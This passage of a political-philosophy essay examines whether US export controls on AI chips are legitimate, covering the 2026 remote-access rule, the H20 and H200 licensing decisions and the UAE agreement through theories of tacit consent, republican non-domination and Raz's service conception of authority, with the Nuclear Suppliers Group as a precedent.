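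Singapore was more careful about whose law it was enforcing. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against businesses that used Singapore to evade them and could help American officials carry out checks there. Within two days of the announcement, a Singaporean minister had spoken to the head of BIS. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that they agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore.

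China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law to govern conduct in another, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports. Global Times is a state newspaper, and China claims similar powers over goods abroad. But there is a gap in the consent argument where the complaint applies. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia has bought no chips and accepted no terms from an American seller, yet the rule may end its contract.

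The Malaysian and Singaporean statements show that both governments expect companies to comply, but not that either government thinks BIS has a right to compliance. People often obey rules out of prudence, so the consent argument needs a way to distinguish agreement from submission.

### Locke and Hume on tacit consent

Tacit consent is agreement someone gives by conduct or silence instead of words. John Locke used the idea to explain why people who had never sworn allegiance to a government should obey it. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts, whether he owns land there, lodges for a week or just travels on the highway.

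Locke's account of land fits the chip rule well, except in two respects. He holds that whoever buys land under a government takes it on the condition of submitting to that government. BIS similarly holds that chips remain under American regulations wherever they go and whoever buys them. But land stays in one place under one government, while a chip in Kuala Lumpur is already under Malaysian law. Locke also says a person who has consented only tacitly can end his duty to obey by selling the land, whereas a Malaysian company generally needs an American licence to sell its advanced chips to another Malaysian company.

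David Hume argued, against Locke, that staying in a country does not show consent to its government when a person has no real choice to leave. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he gives the example of a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compares him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying aboard does not mean that the man consents to the captain's authority. Hume accepted that tacit consent exists, and his best example was a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its government and laws. A company that reads the conditions and then orders the chips looks more like this foreigner than like the sleeping passenger.

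The American philosopher A. John Simmons turned these doubts into a more precise test in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He imagines a chairman who announces a new time for a board meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members' silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for it, know how and when to object, and could do so easily and without great harm. If the chairman required objectors to cut off an arm, the members' silence would not count as consent. Simmons concluded that few people have consented to their governments simply by continuing to live under them.

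He also argued that Locke had confused consenting to a government with benefiting from it. It is easy to make the same mistake about chips. A data-centre company that profits from American technology has already paid for it. If the company also has a duty to obey BIS, that must be because it agreed to.

### A new buyer who receives the notice

Suppose a German data-centre company orders chips in December 2026. Its supplier needs no licence and so must send the notice. The company then knows what the restriction is, but arguably no one has asked for its consent. The notice describes a legal duty that BIS believes exists whatever the company thinks of it. If the company wrote back rejecting American authority, BIS would apply the rule in the same way.

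This doubt does not seem decisive. A museum that forbids photography posts the rule without asking for a signature, and a visitor who reads the sign and walks in has accepted it. The museum can set that condition because it may refuse entry, and the seller may likewise refuse to sell its chips. The German company also has a clear time to object, before it pays, and an easy way to do so, by cancelling the order. It may lose a profitable project if it cancels, but a company that has not yet built anything can invest elsewhere, and losing an opportunity is not the kind of extreme harm Simmons had in mind.

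So the German company has probably consented to a particular limit on particular chips, which is less than the defender of BIS needs. It would break its word if it secretly rented those chips to a Chinese firm, but its consent gives it no general duty to obey BIS. It has a reason to follow the rule it accepted, even if it dislikes that rule, but none to follow a stricter one that BIS may write next year. WilmerHale adds that BIS can notify individual companies that they need licences for further items or destinations. A company that bought chips in December can hardly have agreed to notices that BIS wrote later.

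A new buyer in Malaysia is in a similar position, except that its supplier must usually obtain a licence before shipping. The buyer then has to disclose who will use the chips, a requirement that *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, in The Business Times, describes for Singapore. The buyer will certainly know about the American conditions, perhaps better than the German company does. It can refuse them just as easily, but a company that has already built the halls and signed the power contracts would lose far more by refusing.

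### An operator who bought before the rule

The case for consent is much weaker for a Malaysian operator who installed its chips in 2025 and rents them to Chinese customers. At the time, BIS advised that its regulations did not cover such rentals, because the customer receives no goods or technology. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that before November, data centres in the region could legally serve companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The operator knew that the chips were American and that Washington restricted their export to China, but it had little reason to think that buying them meant accepting limits on whom it could serve from Malaysia.

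BIS disagrees about some of these operators. Holland & Knight reports BIS's position that an older rule always required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia made its cloud partners keep their Chinese business to 49 per cent, which is some evidence that operators knew about a limit near one half. But an operator who stayed at 49 per cent had accepted a much looser limit than the new rule, which 760 chips are enough to trigger.

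BIS had tightened its chip rules repeatedly since 2022, so anyone who bought American chips could see that more restrictions might follow, and a prudent operator would have allowed for the risk. A defender might treat that foresight as consent, but a tenant who expects his landlord to raise the rent has not agreed to the higher rent. If expecting a rule counted as consenting to it, BIS could create consent to any future rule just by being known for changing its rules.

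The 90 days do not give the operator a way to dissent either. It can comply by applying for a licence or by ceasing to serve its Chinese customers. If it does neither, it faces restrictions on future chips. It can comment to BIS, but that will not suspend the rule. The closest it can come to refusing is to sell the chips and leave the business, and even that will usually need American permission, as Locke's case of the landowner showed.

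Refusal may also ruin some operators. The Straits Times cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The day after the announcement, shares in two Malaysian companies with data-centre business fell by nearly 20 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Share prices can overreact, and BIS may grant many licences. An operator with mostly American customers has little to fear. But an operator that borrowed to build for Chinese tenants could lose those tenants if it complied and had no licence, or lose access to future chips if it didn't comply.

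An operator that bought chips before the remote-access rule consented to the terms in force at the time. The state changed those terms after the sale, so it cannot use the purchase to justify the new ones. Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep, is not quite the right comparison, because the operator chose to buy.

### A citizen of the host state

A Malaysian nurse who has never bought a chip has not consented to the rule under any of Simmons's conditions. Nobody has asked her, and she has no deadline for objecting and no way to object that BIS would recognise. She can vote against her own government, but the next one could not change the American rule. The rule may still affect her. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the country's economic growth would be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027 in the worst case it considered, in which data centres face six months of disruption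 and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed.

A defender can say that her consent is unnecessary because the rule gives her no orders. As the previous section argued, people whom a rule affects but does not bind may only have a claim to a hearing. But Malaysia is now writing its own laws to support the American controls. It has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) describes plans to make data centres disclose any chips they hold that are subject to the American controls. These laws will bind Malaysians directly. If Malaysia's parliament passes them after a free debate, their authority comes from Malaysian institutions, not from anyone's purchase of a chip. It is less clear how free that debate can be, since BIS has threatened import restrictions against countries that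 tolerate evasion.

### Can a company's purchase bind its state?

A company can make promises for itself, but it can't bind its government without authority to act for it, and a data-centre operator doesn't have that authority just because it is Malaysian. Nor can a government have consented through purchases it didn't know about. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and on 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of buyers so that Malaysian customs can track the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

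A government that lets its companies sign foreign contracts does not usually submit to the foreign country's regulators. If it did, every state that permits imports would have accepted the authority of every state that exports. One could still argue that Malaysia consented, since it allowed the trade knowing that American chips came with American rules. But Johari's remark supports the view that allowing the trade was not consent, because he left each company to decide whether it was willing to comply.

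Singapore's offer to facilitate American checks is a better example of consent by a state. Wong made the offer openly, and Singapore clearly has the right to permit or forbid what foreign officials do on its territory. The offer is also limited, since Singapore can let an American official inspect a server room without accepting that the United States may decide whom the room's owner serves.

### When there is no comparable supplier

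The new buyer's consent has seemed fairly sound so far because the buyer could refuse. A critic will object that refusal means little when nobody else sells comparable chips. Buchanan and Keohane raised the same doubt about weak states in the World Trade Organization, citing Richard Steinberg's study of the 1986–94 trade talks as showing that poor countries' consent to the new rules was "merely nominal".

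Consent can still count when there is only one supplier. A patient in a town with one surgeon can consent to an operation, and her consent gives him the right to operate. But if the surgeon had persuaded the town to ban all the others, he could hardly cite her choice of him as proof that she accepted his terms freely.

The US government is somewhere between these two surgeons. Nvidia's lead owes much to its engineers, and many companies would buy its chips in an open market. But American rules prevent Taiwanese foundries from offering similar chips on other terms, and BIS has warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's AI chips may break US law. To the extent that BIS keeps the alternatives poor, it cannot cite purchases as evidence that buyers freely agreed.

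How much this matters depends on what the buyer needs. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that wants to use AI loses little by refusing the terms, because it can rent computing power from an American cloud company or buy the less advanced chips that, Johari says, remain unrestricted. Renting from an American company doesn't help a university or ministry that wants to own its AI compute so that no foreign company can switch it off. That buyer's consent is the most doubtful, although it may well read the notice more carefully than the bank does.

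### Express agreement in the Gulf

Governments can avoid the difficulties of tacit consent by agreeing to terms in writing. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in doing this. Since October 2023, the US has required licences for chips going to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and several other countries in the region. In 2024 BIS offered data centres there an easier way to obtain chips if they accepted inspections by American officials, reporting requirements and limits on quantities, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. Host governments might also have to give assurances about how the technology would be used.

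The United States and the UAE signed a broader agreement on AI in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive chips on the condition that the UAE commit to matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips. Emirati government agencies and eight American technology companies are now exempt from that requirement, and G42 and its affiliate Core42 are exempt for the time being.

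The November rule seems to have carried over an existing requirement for the UAE, although Holland & Knight describes it as new. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) shows that BIS had already kept the requirement in July, with the same kind of exception for approved companies. The UAE is not one of the five countries listed as having a high risk of diversion, so the exemption for American-owned companies in those countries does not apply to it.

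The Emirati agreement is far better evidence of consent than a purchase order, because the UAE's government knew the terms, agreed to them, and received something in return. The UAE also had bargaining power that few other recipient states have. It had money to invest, and BIS justified the favourable treatment partly by the country's military partnership with the United States.

It is harder to say whether the UAE agreed freely, because part of what it gained was relief from a restriction that the United States had imposed. Robert Nozick, in his essay *Coercion* (1969), separates offers from threats by comparing what someone proposes with what would normally happen, or what morally ought to happen. If the United States had the right to block the chips, its proposal improved the UAE's position and was an offer. If it had no right to stop a willing Taiwanese manufacturer from selling to Abu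 Dhabi, the proposal was closer to demanding something in return for ending a wrong. Anyone who uses the agreement to prove that American control is legitimate has therefore already assumed that the United States was entitled to impose the restriction.

It also matters who agreed. Buchanan and Keohane give less weight to the consent of governments that do not answer to their people, and the UAE is a federation of monarchies. Its government also did not agree on behalf of every Emirati company. Private firms not on the approved list have to petition BIS through a process that BIS has not defined (National Law Review, *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

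Even the two Emirati firms that the agreement favoured have only temporary approval, which expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Similarly, a Malaysian-owned data centre cannot get the exemption in Malaysia even by promising to obey all the same conditions. BIS has a practical reason for distinguishing by ownership, since American courts can punish an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But a foreign company therefore gains more from coming under an American parent than from consenting to the rules.

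## Changing chip licences for China: the objection from domination

Chinese buyers who accept the current US terms for chip sales have no protection if those terms change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, and then opened the way for sales of a much more powerful chip. Republican political theorists, whose old tradition has no connection to the American party, object to the power the government used in all three decisions, even though the last two helped Chinese buyers and someone who judges only by results might welcome them.

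### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with the American export limits of the time. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it there. dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and that China had previously brought in at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue. The administration relented that summer, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed sales. This deal covered the H20, although Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) attributes it to the H200.

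In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200. This time the government would collect 25 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the seller ships the chips from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, and the government charges a 25 per cent import duty before they leave for China. The chips take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports.

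The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the new policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, limits that admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. The computing power it ships to China may not exceed 50 per cent of what it has shipped to US customers in the same product. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, though it may test only a sample. A Chinese buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission to pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users. The rule does not contain the 25 per cent tariff, although Shivam Kumar, writing on Völkerrechtsblog, lists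 it among the conditions.

An exporter who meets every condition still has no right to a licence. BIS describes the reviews as "discretionary". It can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and exporters who use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they choose another. BIS issued the rule without first inviting comments, as its statute allows. It still presumes it will deny licences for chips sent to China from anywhere except the United States, so exporters can almost never ship directly from Taiwan.

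By May 2026 the US government had approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but they held off buying after guidance from Beijing. Sales later picked up, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped H200 shipments to China, without giving a reason.

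### Congress against the president

Members of Congress have tried to take some of this discretion away from the president. In October 2025 the Senate passed the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* how Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove it from the annual defence bill. BIS put a similar condition in its January rule, but BIS can also remove that condition.

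Six days after that rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would let Congress block a chip licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that lawmakers would have 30 days to act and that the January version would also have revoked existing licences. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a complaint that the bill would restrict the president. It would restrict the president less than Sacks feared, because a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

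By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put a later version into the new defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports that it would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The same package contains the Match Act, which would require US officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines for China and then to impose controls beyond US borders.

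### Freedom as non-domination

Republican theorists often begin with an enslaved man whose kind master never beats him and lets him work, marry and travel as he likes. If freedom just means that nobody interferes, this man is free. Philip Pettit, a leading republican philosopher, thinks he is not, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him. So the man has good reason to study his master's moods and keep him happy.

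Pettit, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, holds that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody has a power of arbitrary interference in it, meaning an ability to interfere intentionally without that person's permission or control. Removing an option or attaching a penalty to it counts as interference. This freedom has to be robust enough to survive if other people became indifferent or hostile. As a rough test, Pettit suggests that free people can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

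He applies the same idea to the world as a whole. People should control their governments, and no foreign state, international agency or multinational company should dominate them as a people. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni defend a similar view in *What is a Free State?* (2016), and argue that states need international institutions to protect their freedom under globalisation. Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) defines domination somewhat differently. For Lovett, the weaker party must depend on the relationship, meaning that it would suffer by leaving, and no effective and commonly known rules can bind the stronger party.

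A shopkeeper who refuses to sell a knife doesn't dominate his customer, because the customer can go next door and so doesn't depend on him. A Chinese company that trains large models has no such choice, given the American limits on Taiwanese foundries. So BIS can dominate foreign buyers even when it only withholds American goods and gives the buyers no orders. This power weakens as Huawei's chips improve, as they have since the first controls.

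China is an awkward case for Pettit because he thinks that only representative states have a valid claim against domination from outside, and China is not a representative state. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke disputes this restriction in *The Domination of States* (2016), arguing that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their fundamental power to constitute their own political order. It is not obvious that restricting chips affects a power that basic. But she is surely right that people still have a complaint against a foreign government even if their own government also ignores them.

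### Licensing officials who are always right

Suppose that every official who decides on chip licences is wise, well informed and impartial. They refuse a licence only when the sale would make people less safe, and they give Chinese people's safety the same weight as everyone else's. They don't ask for a share of the revenue. A hospital in Chengdu that wants H200s to analyse scans gets them whenever it applies.

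Most of the usual complaints about chip controls don't apply in this case. The hospital has its chips, and it can plan ahead because officials who always decide wisely are easy to predict. The republican still objects that the hospital has its chips only because the officials are good. They have the legal power and practical means to refuse the chips, and if they became careless or hostile, neither the hospital nor anyone acting for it could stop them. Pettit makes the same point about a benevolent colonial government, which may serve its subjects well but is under no pressure to continue.

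A defender will answer that these officials never become careless or hostile, because the example says that they always decide wisely. But "always" can mean two things. It may mean that the officials happen to decide well every time, in which case the hospital still depends on their character, as the enslaved man depends on his master's. Or it may mean that something prevents them from deciding badly, such as a law, enforced by a court, under which anyone who meets published safety conditions must get a licence. Under such a law, the officials no longer have the discretion that made the example interesting.

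The remaining complaint seems fairly weak in the imagined case. If the alternative were an accountable agency that sometimes let dangerous sales through, people at risk would have good reason to prefer the wise officials. The hospital would also have good reason to accept a refusal, since the officials know better than it does what is safe.

Outside the example, nobody can pick such officials in advance or ensure they stay in office. The actual decisions also depended partly on personal access to the president. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* treats the H200 decision as a sign of the strong relationship that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built with Trump. A company that needs the president's goodwill has reason to seek his favour, and Pettit's test is meant to detect this kind of deference.

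### Which checks would answer the objection

Fixed rules would partly answer the objection. BIS could promise a licence to every applicant who meets its published conditions, give a year's notice of any change, and honour the licences it has already granted. Nvidia's Chinese customers would then have been able to keep buying the H20 for a while after April 2025. American allies would gain too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that it makes planning harder for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

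Rules of this kind might be enough on Lovett's account, provided BIS could not rewrite them at will. But a permanent, published ban on all AI chips for China would also meet his standard. Chinese buyers would then be worse off than they are now, even though no official could treat them arbitrarily. Pettit requires more, because he thinks the people subject to a power must help set its terms.

The ability to contest a refusal would give them part of that. A refused buyer could demand reasons and appeal to someone other than the official who refused it. The dispute over shrimp and turtles in world trade law shows more clearly how such procedures work. Under the January rule, the exporter applies to BIS and the Chinese buyer only supplies information, so a right of appeal for applicants would help Nvidia more than the hospital.

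Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether a government dominates its citizens. People who lose from a decision should be able to see it as bad luck under a system they share, and not as the work of a hostile or partial will. Chinese buyers can hardly see BIS's decisions this way. BIS writes that US policy recognises "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and it wants China's computing capabilities to stay below America's. A hearing would not change that aim. To change it, Chinese buyers would need someone with enough power to make BIS take their interests into account.

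### The reply that every regulator has this power

Any body that can stop a dangerous sale can also stop a harmless one. If an international chip agency heard the hospital's case, it could refuse the hospital too. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson argues more generally that republicans rely on the people to restrain the government, but a people strong enough to do that could also oppress any one of its members. Niko Kolodny, in *Being Under the Power of Others* (2019), similarly doubts that anyone could escape domination if another's mere ability to interfere with them counted as domination. A state that protects us from one another can also interfere with us.

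Pettit's definition gives a partial answer. Only agents can dominate, and a crowd of citizens who could in theory combine against someone is not yet an agent. BIS is clearly an agent, and an international agency would be too. But if several governments had to agree before the agency refused a licence, no single government could use it on a whim.

This makes the difference between BIS and the agency a matter of degree, and Simpson could fairly say that republicans had promised more than that. But the difference can still be large. One administration made all three decisions about the H20 and the H200 in nine months, and no foreign buyer or government had a vote on any of them. Republicans can drop the claim that a well-designed agency would dominate nobody and still conclude that it would dominate people less than BIS does.

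### Limits that protect Americans

A second reply is that BIS already operates under checks. Congress wrote its statute and can amend it. Courts can hear some challenges, although the statute exempts BIS from much of the ordinary law of judicial review. The Constitution also bans export taxes, and this ban had enough force that hundreds of thousands of chips were routed through the United States on their way to China.

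These checks exist for Americans' benefit. The Gain AI Act would have given American customers priority, and the Overwatch Act would remove discretion that the president has used in Chinese buyers' favour. Such checks can constrain the president without giving Chinese buyers any control over him, just as a colonial power's parliament can tightly control a governor without giving the colonists any say. The Match Act goes further by requiring the president to use his power over Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

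Congress can still make US policy more predictable for foreigners. The 18-month ban on Blackwell chips would be harder to reverse than a licensing policy, so Chinese companies could plan around it. At present they have to interpret remarks such as Trump's suggestion to Fox News, reported in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that the United States might sell them Blackwells in two or three years. The ban would be an improvement by Lovett's standard, though few Chinese companies are likely to welcome it.

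### Domination by AI companies

Republicans also worry about private power, and Pettit lists multinational companies among the bodies that can dominate a people. If advanced AI gives its developers great power over everyone else, there might be more domination without compute controls than with BIS. Someone has to be able to restrain the developers, and BIS has some of the means. The argument is stronger for those who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Claims of that kind matter more to emergency powers, such as those of the UN Security Council.

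This is a good argument for having a regulator, but a weaker one for the H200 rule, which restricts what Chinese companies can buy, leaves American developers free to train what they like, and protects the Americans' supply of chips. A Chinese citizen who fears domination by AI companies may be glad that BIS slows Alibaba down, but the rule doesn't protect her from OpenAI. Pettit also points out that a state can protect people well from private domination and still dominate them itself. The danger from AI companies shows why BIS's power might be worth having, but Chinese citizens would still need some control over how BIS used it.

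### Rare earths as a counterweight

China has found a check of its own in rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It began requiring export licences for seven of these metals in April 2025. On 9 October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign goods as well, through a rule similar to the US foreign direct product rule. Companies anywhere would need Beijing's permission to sell a product if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of its value, according to Mint's *China’s rare-earth escalation threatens trade talks—and the global economy*.

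It worked quickly. On 30 October 2025 Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April ones. In return the United States suspended its new restrictions on companies half-owned by firms on the Entity List, as News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit* reports. According to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, the two governments then had a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals.

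On Pettit's account, this did reduce American domination of China. He thinks a power to interfere is most complete when its holder can use it without penalty or opposition. China had attached a heavy penalty to the use of American power, so for about a year Beijing did not have to rely on American goodwill.

But the protection lasted only while the threats were balanced. In November 2026 BIS issued the remote-access rule, days before the two presidents met again, and Trump said that the United States would have all the minerals it needed within ten months. China had threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. At the summit, according to CNA, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". That would hardly reassure a republican,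 because it makes the peace depend on two men.

The counterweight also belongs to the Chinese government, which can use it for purposes that the hospital in Chengdu doesn't share. Beijing's import policy kept H200s in Hong Kong after Washington had approved the sales. The hospital now needs the goodwill of two governments that it doesn't control.

Companies in third countries have the same problem. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) reports that in January 2026 China began restricting exports of heavy rare earths and powerful magnets to Japanese companies. In February it stopped exports of goods with military uses, including vital rare earths, to 20 Japanese entities that it said supplied Japan's armed forces. If the Match Act passes, Japanese toolmakers will also need American permission to service restricted machines they have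 already sold to China. Washington and Beijing had some protection from each other because each could harm the other, but a Japanese toolmaker may now have to satisfy both.

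## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: authority justified by the service it gives

The republican complaint about American chip licences is that foreign buyers have no control over the officials who grant them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority could be legitimate without such control, and without anyone's consent, if people did better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. He called this the service conception of authority. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a good test of this conception because it is the closest precedent for what the chip-producing states are doing. Its 48 governments agree among themselves on conditions for selling nuclear goods and apply them to buyers everywhere.

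### How the group works

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. According to the Wilson Center, US officials were already worried about growing competition to sell reactors, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorised secret diplomacy on the problem. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, began meeting in London in 1975. They published their first guidelines in 1978.

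The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, circulates the Nuclear Suppliers Group's documents. In one of the latest, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group says it has no formal secretariat or legally binding rules. Each government puts the group's guidelines into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The group works by consensus, so any participant can block a change.

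The guidelines cover two lists of goods. The trigger list contains goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and equipment for enriching uranium. The group added the second list, which contains dual-use industrial goods, in 1992 in response to Iraq's illicit use of such imports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

A government that wants goods on the trigger list must promise not to use them for a nuclear explosive and must protect them from theft. If it passes them on, the next recipient must make the same promises. Suppliers keep more control over some goods. Under the version of the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), a country that receives an enrichment plant should agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. BIS attaches similar end-use rules to chips.

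Since 1992 the group has also required full-scope safeguards. Before it can buy, a country without recognised nuclear weapons must open all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors, including any reactor it built without foreign help. The group therefore uses the threat of refusal to regulate the rest of the buyer's nuclear programme as well as the goods supplied. Even a buyer that accepts these terms has no right to the goods, because each supplier must still satisfy itself that the sale would not help anyone make a bomb.

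### Complaints from outside the group

Most buyers belong to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) report in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* that many developing countries think the suppliers have broken this bargain, and that critics have called the group a "cartel". The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, wants agreements that all countries negotiate together. China participates in the group but has sponsored UN resolutions that raise this complaint, which passed with growing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024.

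In its 2026 account, the Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges that outsiders had no part in making the guidelines and says it understands their concerns. But it denies that the rules discriminate. On its website, the group points out that most participants are big importers themselves and must give the same assurances as everyone else. It also states that almost all refusals have concerned countries whose nuclear programmes inspectors could not fully check, though it gives no figures.

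The reply is partly convincing, because a rule is less likely to be oppressive if the people who make it also live under it. But only importers inside the group can block a new condition. The group lists outside governments that declare they will follow its guidelines, but this status gives them, in the group's words, "no rights or privileges". The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers are also exempt from the full-scope condition. Brazil, a member of the group, has resisted a stricter form of inspection, arguing in part that those five have done too little to disarm.

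### Raz's service conception

These complaints, which would be nearly decisive if legitimacy depended on having a say, carry less weight in the theory Raz set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), because it makes the benefit to the outsiders more important. Raz gives the example of an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle a dispute. She should decide on reasons that already apply to them, such as what they promised each other, and ignore her own interests. Under his dependence thesis, an authority should likewise base its directives on reasons its subjects already have. Those reasons can include duties to other people, such as a duty not to endanger them.

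Under the normal justification thesis, a body A usually has authority over B if B would probably act better on B's own reasons by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. This might be so because A knows more, is less biased, or can coordinate people who would otherwise get in one another's way.

According to the pre-emption thesis, the directive then replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to weigh. If the two parties reconsidered the merits after the ruling and obeyed only when they agreed with it, they would gain nothing from having an arbitrator. They may still reject the ruling if the arbitrator took a bribe.

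In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz limits the argument to matters on which it is more important to act rightly than to decide for oneself. He calls this the independence condition. For example, a matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but nobody would have a duty to marry the person chosen.

An institution can therefore have authority over some people and some matters but not others. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may have no duty to defer to her government about drug safety even if other citizens do. A group of suppliers might likewise have authority over a country on exports but not on enrichment, or over that country but not its neighbour. Where it has authority, its directives are binding. Buchanan and Keohane ask for less, because they think global institutions generally do not claim the strong authority that philosophers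 attribute to states.

John Tasioulas applies the theory to international law in *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2010), with the same piecemeal result. He keeps a version of the independence condition, so states can still decide some matters for themselves. Samantha Besson, in *The Authority of International Law* (2009), adds that one must consider the people within a state, not just the state itself. A dictator may want a nuclear bomb that his citizens have good reason not to want, and a rule that hinders him may serve them well.

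### Whether recipient states do better by complying

The group describes itself in terms close to Raz's. In a presentation on its work, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) called its guidelines and lists "a global good". Indonesia, which belongs to the NPT but not to the group, is a reasonable test case. It has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, it has a duty not to help others build them, and it would be less safe if its neighbours acquired them.

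The group probably does serve Indonesia through its control lists. A customs officer in Jakarta can't be expected to know which pumps and valves matter to a centrifuge. The group has a committee of nuclear scientists and practitioners for this. They draft entries for new technology and discuss removing items that have become too common to control, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). Participating governments also tell one another when they refuse a licence for dual-use goods, and they consult the government that refused before approving a similar sale. This coordination makes it harder for a secret weapons programme to try one seller after another, and Indonesia could not have arranged it by itself.

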